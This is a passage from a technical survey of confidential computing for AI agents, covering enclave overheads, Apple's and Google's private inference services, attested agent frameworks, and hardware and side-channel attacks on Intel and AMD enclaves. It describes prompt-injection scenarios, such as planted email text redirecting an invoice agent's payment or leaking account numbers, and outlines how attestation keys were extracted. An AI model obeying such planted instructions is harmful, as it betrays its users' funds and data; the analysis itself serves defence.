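A small test program revealed another cause of delay. To produce each token, the processor submits many short jobs to the GPU. In confidential mode, each submission travels over an encrypted command channel, which increases the time it takes from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. The program imitated one token-producing step of a language model, with 181 submissions. When it submitted the jobs separately, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, or 2.41 times. When it combined them into a single graph, which the processor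 submits once, the step took only 1.04 times as long as without confidential mode. The GPU's calculations therefore run at almost full speed, and nearly all the delay comes from submitting jobs to it.

Asad and Grunseid conclude that each step takes roughly 12 microseconds longer per submission, a figure they call a floor. For their own test program, this rule predicts an increase of about 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured increase was 3.7. It fits better for vLLM, another common server program, which captures the step in pieces and still makes about 185 submissions. The rule again predicts 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured increase was 2.28. This delay cut throughput by a third when the server was handling only a few requests per batch. Larger batches spread the same delay over more work.

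When a model runs on several GPUs, the traffic between them also needs encryption, and better software can't remove the resulting slowdown. The slowdown is greatest while the model processes its input, because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data during that stage. With inputs of 1,024 tokens, performance fell by 14.4% when the model generated 256 tokens and by about 1% when it generated 2,048.

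This is unfavourable for agents, which often read a long text and then write a short tool call. In another test with 256-token answers, the loss grew from 9% for inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. The loss was 11% on the shorter inputs and 2% on the longest for a different model, whose work was divided so that the GPUs exchanged less data. The headline range of 1 to 3% may therefore be too low for the invoice assistant if its model needs several GPUs. Reusing the KV cache from earlier steps should help.

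The cache has to stay on the GPU for this to work well. Some servers move it to main memory while an agent waits for a tool, to make room for other users. Asad and Grunseid found that copies between the processor and the GPU were 15 to 19 times slower in confidential mode. They also found that the mode disables NVIDIA's tools for analysing GPU performance, because these could leak protected data, so engineers have less information when they investigate a slow server. The mode did not increase power consumption and reserved only 700 megabytes of the GPU's memory.

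Results on older hardware are mixed. Forough and colleagues cite losses of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's H100. Schambach and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters on the newer H200 and report an overhead of 35 to 63%, which shrank as the server handled more requests at once. Their latency figures suggest that the unprotected server was 35 to 63% faster, which means protection reduced throughput by about 26 to 39%, close to the loss on the unmodified SGLang server. Their additional protection against administrators added no measurable overhead to inference.

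### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. At first it ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the service:

- Stateless computation means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of them afterwards.
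- Enforceable guarantees rest on technical controls, so they don't depend on employees following a policy.
- No privileged runtime access means that even Apple's administrators have no special way into a running server that would expose users' data.
- Non-targetability means that an attacker can't single out one person's requests without attacking the system broadly.
- Verifiable transparency means that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it is what the servers run.

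In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, including agents that use tools. The Google servers use Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. Apple still controls the software, and its devices send data only to servers whose software Apple has cryptographically approved.

Apple also added protections beyond those of an ordinary confidential virtual machine. For any component that could be misused to extract users' data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. If an attacker stole one manufacturer's signing key, a forged report would still lack the other company's confirmation. Apple can add entries to a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, but can't change old ones without detection. This makes it harder to slip in a machine that was modified before delivery.

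A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and receives no outside input, so an attacker who takes over the software that processes requests doesn't automatically get the keys. Another process reads incoming network data first. Apple also restarts the shared inference software frequently, which limits how long an intruder could remain in it.

Most enclave designs try to keep the host's software out of the trusted computing base. Apple includes all of it, from the firmware to the host operating system, and subjects it to inspection. This makes the base larger, but it accounts for the possibility that software outside a confidential virtual machine may still learn something through side channels, such as the timing of operations.

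Outsiders can check a good deal of this. Apple promises to publish all the binaries and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. Researchers can examine whether the software stores requests or gives administrators access, and use attestation to check that a server is running the version they examined. The hardware ledger is harder to verify. Researchers can detect changes to its entries, but they can't tell from the ledger alone whether a machine in Google's data centre still matches its entry.

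Attestation identifies a server's software and firmware, but a flaw in either or a physical attack on the server could still expose a request. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* therefore overstates the protection when it describes the arrangement as cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data at any point. The article also quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what would happen if a government ordered Google to hand over data. If the protections hold, Google could hand over only ciphertext. An order to help tamper with the machines would be a harder case, because Google has physical access to them.

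Apple announced the extension as a preview and said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the binaries and attestation records for a particular server are better evidence of its protection than the June announcement. Apple also planned to publish more technical detail in an updated security guide later in the year.

### Google's Private AI Compute and confidential TPU

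Google announced a similar inference service in November 2025, which runs Gemini models for Pixel phone features such as transcript summaries. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promises that the data remain accessible to the user and no one else, "not even Google". The phone uses attestation and encryption to connect to the protected servers, which also attest to one another before exchanging data. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) adds that relays run by other companies hide the user's network address, and that anonymous tokens keep the authorization check separate from the request. Both measures make it harder to pick out one person's requests.

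The models run on Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. In a technical brief, Google describes a "hardened TPU platform" with security "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, another term for an enclave) and says there is no administrative access to the running software. The brief doesn't make clear how much of the protection comes from encrypted memory and how much from locked-down software.

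Google paid the security firm NCC Group to examine the system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the architecture and selected components, including the code for attestation and encryption, the relay that hides network addresses and the server that receives requests. The firm says ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public summary.

The consultants found three problems in how Google implemented attestation. They also found that timing differences in the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google rates this risk as low because traffic from many users makes it hard to match a request to a person. The findings suggest that the review was serious, but it covered only parts of the system as it stood in 2025, so it gives users less assurance than being able to check the current software themselves.

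On 9 November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced a TPU system for confidential computing. The 8tx combines Google's accelerator with AMD processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. The TPU comes under the processor's SEV protection and gets direct access to protected memory only after a check of its identity and security settings. Prompts and model weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU, and hardware isolation protects them during computation.

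Google and AMD call this the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. If so, the TPUs Google described a year earlier for Private AI Compute probably had a different and perhaps weaker kind of protection. But the companies may mean only that cloud customers couldn't rent such a system before.

Outsiders could verify very little about the 8tx in mid-November. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed it as "Coming soon", and TechRadar noted that Google had not published key security details. Google's claim of a "near-zero" performance penalty is also hard to assess without a paired test like the one on NVIDIA's chips.

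Google plans to let selected customers install the system in their own data centres. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that it lowers the risk that a site's operators will access sensitive data, even in buildings owned by someone else. However, SEV-SNP was not designed to withstand invasive attacks by someone with physical access to the running machine. Google would need to show what protection the 8tx adds against such attacks.

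## Putting a whole agent pipeline inside enclaves

Confidential inference means running one model call inside an enclave, with the model on a confidential GPU. For the invoice assistant, this protects the context window and the KV cache while the model server holds them. The orchestrator, the stored notes and the mailbox and payment credentials may still be on an ordinary machine, where the infrastructure operator can read them. A confidential agent keeps all of these inside attested enclaves and makes its tool calls from there. Forough and colleagues find that results on inference carry over poorly to memory, tool calls and cooperation between agents.

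The obvious way to build a confidential agent system is to give every agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues measured the overhead of this design on AMD's SEV-SNP. Each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and a server can run only about 500 of them. Agents on the same server have to encrypt their messages to each other because the messages pass through memory the hypervisor can read. In a simulation with 10,000 agents, 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds for their agent to start work.

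### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

Omega, the system that Bodea and colleagues built, puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and connects it to a confidential GPU. It relies on an SEV-SNP feature that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels, so that code at a lower level can't read memory reserved for a higher one. A small trusted monitor has the highest privilege and sets the permissions. The orchestrator runs one level below, together with the code that handles storage, networking and the GPU. The agents and the model server share the lowest level, so the privilege levels don't separate them from one another. The platform software above them gives each agent its own address space, but a bug in that software could expose one agent's memory to another.

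An agent in Omega can't access the network or the disk directly. When the mail-reading sub-agent reports an invoice, the orchestrator checks the message and passes it on through shared memory. The message isn't encrypted because it never leaves the virtual machine. Long-term notes go into an encrypted log on ordinary storage, and a trusted counter lets Omega detect if the operator restores an older version of the log.

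The assistant's behaviour also depends on the model's maker, the agent's developer and the owners of the tools. Omega treats their components as untrusted until it has measured them. Attesting everything for each task would be slow because the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega therefore uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. The user checks the platform and its GPU once and agrees on an encryption key with the platform. Omega measures the model and the agent's code at first use and keeps the hashes. After each task, it measures only the request, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. It then combines these measurements with the stored hashes in one report.

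Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega instance, provided the chips' own attestation works. The proof covers the attestation protocol but not what an agent later sends to its tools.

For that, Omega has a policy language. Before any call to a tool or another agent, the orchestrator compares the call with rules that the agent can neither change nor bypass. A rule for the invoice assistant could be:

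allow the call if destination = payment service ∧ function = submit payment ∧ account ∈ approved accounts ∧ number of calls ≤ 1 ∧ user approves

The developer writes such a rule with blanks that the user fills in with each request. A check takes about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a model call takes.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on five types of attack, including one close to the invoice example. In that attack, a user asks for a transfer of 125 dollars, and planted text tells the agent to add 1,000 to the amount. About 98% of all attacks succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them. However, the researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind and did not report tests against attackers who adapted to it. The defence against the altered transfer was to ask the user for approval, which works only if the confirmation screen shows the amount and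 the user reads it.

Blocking an attack also doesn't guarantee that the agent completes the user's task. The strongest model tested made the correct tool call in 99% of cases with clean text, 71% with planted instructions, and 81% with planted instructions when a policy was also in place. The weakest did so in 76%, 18% and 27% of cases.

Omega is much more efficient than running one virtual machine per agent. A new agent starts in about a tenth of a second, memory use is roughly a tenth as high, and messages between agents arrive three to seven times faster. But the researchers' claim that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments is too strong, because each turn of an agent's loop took 7% longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers. The model's throughput fell by less than 3%.

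The prototype also lacked the privilege levels and measured startup that the design depends on. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a separate test that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. That estimate addresses speed, but nobody has yet shown on a complete system that a compromised agent can't access the orchestrator's memory.

### AgenTEE and CAEC: separate enclaves that share memory

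*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that run on the user's phone or another personal device. This keeps personal data away from the cloud, but the makers of the model and the agent have to put their work on a machine they don't control. AgenTEE places the agent's runtime, the model and each third-party application in separate realms, which are Arm's confidential virtual machines. Every realm starts from a public image, and the realm's owner sends the model weights, hidden instructions or application secrets only after checking the attestation.

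The design protects these providers more than it protects the user. AgenTEE assumes users trust their own device, and it passes their requests to the agent through an ordinary app. Malware that controlled the phone's operating system could read what the employee typed, but not the model's weights.

The reported overhead is less than 5.15% compared with ordinary processes on the same device. This covers only the exchange between the agent and the model, with no calls to third-party applications. The models had at most about a billion parameters and ran on a board so slow that one answer took between a minute and a half and eight minutes, so a fixed delay of a second would barely change the percentage. In one setup, the time spent in the model alone rose by 6.57%, which is above the reported 5.15% limit.

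No chip with Arm CCA was on sale at the time, so the AgenTEE researchers used a prototype called OpenCCA. According to *OpenCCA* (2025), the prototype runs realms in the part of the processor meant for ordinary software. The measurements therefore only approximate the overhead of real CCA hardware, as the researchers acknowledge.

AgenTEE's realms communicate through CAEC, an earlier system from much of the same team. Normally, a confidential virtual machine's memory is either private or visible to the hypervisor. To exchange an invoice, two such machines have to encrypt it, copy it through the visible part and decrypt it. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changed Arm's trusted firmware so that realms can attest to each other and then share a region of memory that neither the hypervisor nor any other realm can access. This cut the processor cycles needed for communication by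 a factor of up to 209. Two realms could also share one copy of a language model, which reduced the system's memory use by 17 to 44%.

CAEC can't run on SEV-SNP without hardware changes, because AMD uses a separate key for each virtual machine. Omega gets fast shared memory on AMD chips by keeping all the agents in one virtual machine, but this makes the separation between them weaker.

### AttestMCP: checking who runs a tool

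Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found in *Breaking the Protocol* that a tool server could claim any capability without proof and could send the model text labelled as coming from the user. The protocol also did not prevent one server's output from steering calls to another.

Their extension, AttestMCP, requires each server to present a certificate that lists what it may do. It authenticates every message, labels text that comes from a server and asks for the user's approval before data moves from one server to another. AttestMCP doesn't use enclaves, although Forough and colleagues describe it as backed by them. "Attestation" here means that an authority, such as the company behind the agent platform, has signed the server's certificate. The assistant can use the certificate to check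 who runs the supplier database, but not what code the database is running.

In 847 attack scenarios with models from 2024, AttestMCP reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added about 8 milliseconds per message. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from content that a legitimate server had retrieved, such as the email with the white text. The results for attacks that spread between servers look too favourable. With AttestMCP, 8.7% of these succeeded, the same rate as when the researchers banned all data flow between servers, and that ban lowered task completion from 94% to 62%. AttestMCP's default is to ask the user, which let 32% through in a separate comparison of isolation levels. The 8.7% figure is probably based on a user who reviews every request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot warn that people may get used to clicking "Allow".

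### From attestation to privacy

Suppose the company runs its invoice assistant in a system like Omega, and the attestation report passes every check. The argument that the invoice data are then private needs four premises:

1. The hardware stops outsiders from reading the enclave's memory or forging its reports.
2. The measured code is the code that the company intended to trust.
3. Every component that handles the data is inside the enclave.
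4. The code inside won't itself send the data to the wrong recipient.

Omega, AgenTEE and CAEC assume most of the first premise. All three exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat models, so they offer no assurance against a cloud company that attaches probes to its own servers.

Confidence that the measured code is the intended code depends on how well someone examined the orchestrator before approving its measurement. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training, or a program with a back door, will still pass attestation if it was compromised before it was measured. A correct measurement also doesn't show that the orchestrator's stored data are current, since the operator may have restored an older copy.

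The premise that every component is inside an enclave fails once the assistant uses a mailbox and a bank. Even if the assistant runs in an enclave, the mail provider had a readable copy of the invoice before the assistant fetched it, and the bank has to read the account number to make the payment. Metere (2026) addresses this in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* because his company wanted its agent to use Gmail through servers that Google runs. He proposes letting the agent's host decide which outside servers to admit, for how sensitive a task, and which of their tools the agent may call. This limits what the agent does with the mail provider, but the provider can still read the mail.

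Data also leave traces on the way to these outside services. An infrastructure operator that can't read any message may still see that the assistant contacted the mail server, then the supplier database, then the bank. Forough and colleagues note that such patterns can reveal that a sensitive task is under way.

Even if the mail provider and the bank also ran attested enclaves, a planted instruction could make the argument's last premise false. The white text in the email could contain an instruction to send the account numbers of ten other suppliers to an outside address "for verification". If the model follows it, the orchestrator calls the mail tool as it would for any other message. The enclave encrypts the connection, so the cloud company can't see the leak. The attestation report remains valid because the code hasn't changed.

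Omega's policies can stop this leak if they forbid mail to unknown addresses. The protection then comes from the rule, and attestation shows only that the orchestrator was enforcing it. The rule wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over a real supplier's mailbox and the assistant was allowed to reply to suppliers.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a similar use of attestation for filters. An enclave runs a public filter around a developer's private agent and signs a hash of the user's input and the agent's answer. Without seeing the agent's code, the user can confirm that the filter processed the exchange, but the filter may still have classified it incorrectly.

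If the hardware and the code are sound, the infrastructure operator can't read the copies of the invoice that stay inside the enclave. This guarantee is narrower than full privacy, but it is still a large gain for a company that distrusts its cloud provider.

### Why intent can get lost between attested agents

Attestation usually involves one verifier and one enclave, but in the invoice task the employee deals with the orchestrator, the orchestrator with the mail-reading sub-agent, and each agent with its tools. Even if the employee's company has verified the orchestrator and the orchestrator has verified the sub-agent, the company can't automatically trust the sub-agent. According to Forough and colleagues, whether it should depends on the claims in each attestation report and on whether the orchestrator has authority to vouch for others. No current enclave platform handles this by itself.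 Different hardware along the chain is a smaller obstacle. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes a system called CrossGuard in which Intel and AMD enclaves attest to each other.

Even a complete set of valid reports would not record what the employee wanted. Suppose she writes, "Pay the March invoice if the bank details match our records." The orchestrator tells the sub-agent to fetch the invoice and its bank details. The sub-agent reads the planted text and answers, "Bank details updated and confirmed." The orchestrator treats this answer as the check she asked for and submits the payment, although nobody has compared the account number with the company's records. Every program still matches its measurement, and every message is authentic.

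*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. Signed records can help investigators find the step at which the user's intent was lost. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the software around a model, not the model, should hash and sign each output. When one company's agent delegates to another's, both companies sign the record. If only the receiving company signed, a thief with its key could forge a delegation. These signatures provide evidence after an incident but don't prevent a bad payment.

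A more direct remedy is to check the action. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent declares what it is about to do and receives an identifier for that action. Independent services then check the action's preconditions, and each signs a statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time. For the invoice, the supplier database could sign a statement that the account belongs to the supplier. The agent couldn't forge this statement or reuse one from an earlier payment.

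This would have caught the fraud, because the comparison would not have depended on what the sub-agent reported. But someone has to decide in advance that payments need such a check. That is easy for bank details and much harder for a condition the employee adds on the spot, such as paying only if the delivery was complete.

### Attesting how a model was made and tested

A hash of a model's weights identifies the model but doesn't show how well it works. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to statements about a model's history and use. The system runs an operation, such as training, testing or answering a question, inside an Intel TDX virtual machine with a confidential GPU, then signs hashes of all inputs and outputs.

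The report for an answer r to a question q contains hashes of the model M, its tokenizer T (which turns text into tokens), the question, the answer and the conversation history H. It supports the claim that r = M(T(H ∥ q)), where ∥ joins two texts in order. The report for a test contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score. If the model's hash is the same in both reports, the company knows that the model that processed its invoice is the one that got the score. The researchers used tests of general knowledge and translation, but a test of resistance to planted instructions should work the same way.

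Training data are often too large for the enclave's memory, so the training program reads records from an unprotected disk in random order. An ordinary running hash would change with that order. The researchers instead hash each record dᵢ together with its position i and multiply the results modulo a large prime q to get ∏ h(dᵢ ∥ i) mod q. This product is the same in any reading order, but it changes if the operator alters a record or swaps two of them.

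Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. A session of 50 questions with an 8-billion-parameter model took 256 seconds instead of 227, about 13% longer. They report 11.4% for this session because they divide the added time by the new total. A single question took 43 seconds instead of 14.5. In both cases, nearly all the extra time went into hashing, mostly of the model's weights, so a server that hashed the weights once at startup could spread that time over many users.

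These reports would strengthen the premise that the company is using the intended model. They are weaker evidence of the employee's intent, because the system hashes the planted email along with the rest of the conversation history. An investigator could rule out tampering in transit by comparing the hash of the sub-agent's answer with the hash of what the orchestrator received, but matching hashes would not show that the answer was true.

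### Which parts of an agent have mature protection

Forough and colleagues compared seven systems against nine security goals. Besides Omega, AttestMCP and CAEC, they included three systems for confidential inference. TEESlice keeps only the sensitive parts of a model in an enclave, CMIF runs the first step on the user's side and disguises sensitive words, and TEEChat runs a chat model in a confidential virtual machine. The seventh, BlockA2A, combines enclaves with a shared ledger of what agents did.

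| Goal | Full coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential input | CMIF, TEEChat, Omega | TEESlice |
| Confidential model | TEESlice, TEEChat, Omega | CMIF |
| Unaltered execution | TEEChat, Omega | TEESlice, CMIF |
| Confidential memory | CAEC | TEESlice, CMIF, TEEChat, Omega |
| Unaltered tool calls | Omega, AttestMCP | None |
| Authentic messages | Omega, AttestMCP | CAEC, BlockA2A |
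| Record of where data came from | AttestMCP, BlockA2A | Omega, CAEC |
| Protection against old or replayed data | None | Omega, AttestMCP, CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Resistance to side channels | None | CMIF, TEEChat, Omega |

Protection is most mature for the first three goals, which concern a single model call. No system fully covers both memory and tool calls. The invoice assistant needs protection for both because it stores supplier details and makes payments.

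"Full coverage" means a paper describes a mechanism for the goal, so the table probably makes the field look better than it is. The table gives Omega partial credit for resisting side channels, although Bodea and colleagues exclude them from their threat model. Forough and colleagues also cite Omega's attack tests as evidence that tool servers are trivial to impersonate without attestation, but those tests did not include impersonation. AttestMCP uses no enclaves, so Omega is the only enclave system in the table with full coverage of tool calls, and its prototype ran without the isolation inside the virtual machine.

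CAEC earns its full mark for memory by letting enclaves share working memory while they run, but it has no store for the notes an assistant keeps from month to month. Omega's encrypted log comes closer, but Forough and colleagues know of no deployed system that protects the databases agents usually search for long-term memories. AgenTEE, which is not in the table, adds an agent to CAEC's shared memory and gives third-party applications their own realms. Its published measurements don't include any tool calls.

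## Attacks on enclaves and how far they reach

An enclave can hide the invoice from the infrastructure operator only if nobody outside it can read its memory or forge its attestation reports. Since September 2025, researchers have done both on Intel and AMD servers. The risk to the company depends on whether an attack requires physical access to the server, control of its system software, or only the ability to observe its activity.

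### Attacks on the memory bus

Data travels between the processor and the memory modules over wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record or change the signals on those wires. An enclave's data crosses the bus only as ciphertext, so a recording should be useless.

Encrypted memory can still reveal what a program is doing, because server processors encrypt it deterministically. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the ciphertext depends only on the key, the physical address and the data. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the memory bus both times. An observer who knows the few values a program could be writing can match each one to its ciphertext and follow what the program does without decrypting anything.

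Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the server version dropped this protection in a redesign that raised the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Such matching works much better on the signing of an attestation report than on an email, where each encrypted block could contain too many different texts. The software in Intel's signing enclave picks a secret random number k and uses it in a long multiplication. For speed, it takes k a few bits at a time and fetches a precomputed value for each group from a small table. Chuang and colleagues recovered k by matching the ciphertext of each fetched value to an entry in the table.

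A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n. Here z is a hash of the signed message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Anyone who has k can compute the private key from a single signature, using d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n.

WireTap exploited the weakness in September 2025 to attack SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. A month later, TEE.fail extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They also had to modify the server's operating system to place the data they wanted on the one memory module they could observe. An attacker therefore needs both administrator rights and physical access to the server, and the cloud company has both. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*,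 a 2026 essay whose author works at a company that builds on enclaves, estimates that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

AMD's newest processors hide even the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from an attacker with access to the memory bus. The result for AMD is still narrower, because Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine on such a processor, but not AMD's own attestation key. For the invoice assistant, the theft of an application key could still be serious, for instance if the bank accepts payment orders signed with it.

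Battering RAM, also from 2025, changes the signals instead of recording them. It works on DDR4 servers with SGX or SEV-SNP, and KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. After the earlier BadRAM attack, in which memory modules misreported their size, AMD added a startup check for two addresses that point to the same memory location. The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally during startup and starts redirecting protected addresses later "with just a flip of a switch", its makers told The Hacker News (2025).

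SEV-SNP's table of page owners can't prevent this, because the interposer changes the address after the processor has checked and sent it. The attacker can therefore replay old pages, which the table was meant to stop. Intel (2025) acknowledges that the researchers could read and write SGX enclave memory at will.

### What one stolen attestation key allows

The key that Chuang and colleagues recovered is the one Intel certifies for each machine, and it is used to certify the keys that sign individual reports. With it, they could sign a report for any software on any computer, without an enclave. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level.

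Suppose an attacker with such a key runs the payment software on an ordinary server. When the key-management service asks for a report, the attacker fills in the approved measurement, the service's random number and their own public key. The signature is valid and the firmware version is recent, so the service sends the invoice's key to a machine whose memory anyone with administrator rights can read.

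A forged processor report also undermines GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as coming from their own machine, and then ran a chat model's front end and a programming notebook without any protection. They did this without breaking the GPU, because a customer relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to check which GPU it is using, and the forged report removes the reason to trust that software.

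An outsider with a stolen key still has to get the company's traffic to the false machine. This is easy in blockchain networks that let anyone add a server with a valid report. WireTap demonstrated this on the test network of one such project, Secret Network, by joining it and receiving the secret seed that its servers share. Diverting traffic is much harder when the company rents from a named cloud provider, because the provider decides which machine receives it. But that same control would help a dishonest provider, which could open one of its own servers, take the key, and make any number of ordinary machines look confidential.

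### Software control of the host: EPYC Milan

Interposer attacks require physical access to the server, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack that works entirely from software on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host, including the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, but SEV-SNP's threat model already assumes an attacker with that control.

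Each chip contains a secret root seed, from which it derives the key that signs attestation reports. AMD wanted to stop old firmware with a known flaw from signing as a newer version, so code fixed permanently in the chip hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result. If x₂₅₅ is the root seed and xᵢ₋₁ = H(xᵢ), firmware with version number v receives a secret derived from xᵥ. Version 5 is 250 hashes away from the seed and version 3 is 252. Someone who breaks into version 3 can get version 2's secret by hashing further, but would have to reverse the hash function to get version 5's. The chip builds such a chain in turn for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode.

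The chain starts with the root seed. Anyone who has the seed can compute the secret for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet, and can sign reports that show a machine as fully patched even if it isn't.

Shen and Qin obtained the seed in two stages. In the first, which they call MilanLaunchy, they ran their own code on the security processor by loading an old bootloader. Milan checks the signature on the encrypted firmware but never checks the decrypted code, so an attacker who can influence the decryption can change what runs. The second stage, BadFuse, targeted the fuses, tiny one-time switches in which the chip stores the seed. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses after startup but had left a way to write to them, and the effects of writing revealed the seed.

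AMD answered each stage separately. Its *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021, and does not discuss the seed. AMD told Shen and Qin that its internal expert saw no need to act on BadFuse, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

This answer doesn't address the discovery. The 2021 fix never prevented the break-in, because AMD can't alter the code fixed in the chip and Milan doesn't stop the host from loading an old bootloader. The fix only forced the compromised firmware to sign with an old version's key, which customers could reject. An attacker with the root seed can sign with the newest version's key instead, and an update can't replace the seed because it is in the fuses.

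The result applies only to AMD's Milan processors. Later ones also check the decrypted firmware, so the attack's first stage fails on them. A company that uses SEV-SNP can avoid this attack by refusing to send secrets to Milan machines, and should probably do so even if the cloud provider charges less for them.

Two further attacks from 2026 also require control of the host. As Shen and Qin summarise them, StackWarp exploits a fault in how processor cores track a program's stack, and can corrupt data or redirect a program inside a confidential virtual machine, while Fabricked bypasses SEV-SNP's protections by interfering with how data is routed within the chip during startup. AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers for flaws of this kind, so a verifier can require a patched machine. On Milan, however, an attacker who has the seed can forge the version number as well.

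A malicious host can also exploit gaps in what the measurement covers. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain code. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack in which the host used these tables to run its own code in the virtual machine's operating system. The attack worked because the startup measurement left the tables out. According to the essay on permissionless TEEs, Google Cloud published no signed reference values for its tables, which would leave customers with nothing to compare them against.

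An attacker who broke the signature scheme could forge reports without any hardware flaw. This possibility drew attention in early December 2026, when US officials urged a faster move away from current cryptography because of unpublished discoveries, though The Record reported that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". As Asad and colleagues note, AMD signs attestation reports with ECDSA, a widely used scheme that post-quantum signatures are meant to replace. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished discoveries affect ECDSA, so the warnings alone don't justify rejecting today's reports. They are still a reason to include attestation in any plan for replacing older cryptography, because the chip makers and every verifier would have to change together.

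### What the host can learn without breaking the encryption

The hypervisor still manages an enclave's memory and shares the processor's caches with it, so it can often detect which parts of memory a program uses, even though it can't read them. For a language model, the pattern of memory use can be enough to recover the prompt.

The leak occurs in the tokenizer, which looks up each piece of text in a large table, normally on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recorded which table entries a tokenizer accessed inside an Intel TDX virtual machine and inferred the text from them. They tested two small models with 500 short questions and 500 invented personal profiles, and observed each prompt only once.

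| What they recovered | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, average similarity to the original | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions without any error | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Card number, expiry date and security code together | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The attacker first has to find the table in memory, which took about six hours of sending test prompts. The location then stays valid until the program restarts. The attacker also needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights. The test machine had a single processor core, so a server handling many prompts at once might be harder to observe. Still, an account number is much like a card number, and the assistant sends it through the tokenizer every time it calls the model.

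According to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replied that software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks if developers follow its guidance. AMD replied that the techniques are among the side channels it had already documented and excluded from its threat model. Intel is right that software can help, but when Hornetz and colleagues tried a lookup table that hides which entry the program reads, lookups became 52 to 369 times slower. They considered this acceptable for short prompts, since each lookup still took only microseconds.

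Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrongly report in *OTRO* that the TDXRay team found this defence impractical, but their own measurements support that view for longer prompts. Even a tuned version of the table made users wait about three times as long for the first word of an answer. Their alternative stores the table in a secret shuffled order and reshuffles it before the pattern of lookups can reveal anything. Reshuffling is slow, but the tokenizer never changes its tables, so the system can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while using the others. The GPU also starts on the first part of a prompt while the CPU is still splitting the rest into tokens. For three of the four models they tested, the system added no delay at production-scale prompt lengths. The host can still see how long the prompt is.

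The host can observe more than memory. *SparSEEty* (2026), an attack on systems that load only parts of a model at a time, also uses the order in which a virtual machine asks for new memory and the disk blocks it requests. The paper concerns model servers, but an agent that keeps encrypted notes on the host's disk probably has a similar problem. If the agent reads the same blocks before every payment to one supplier, the host's operator may learn to recognise that supplier.

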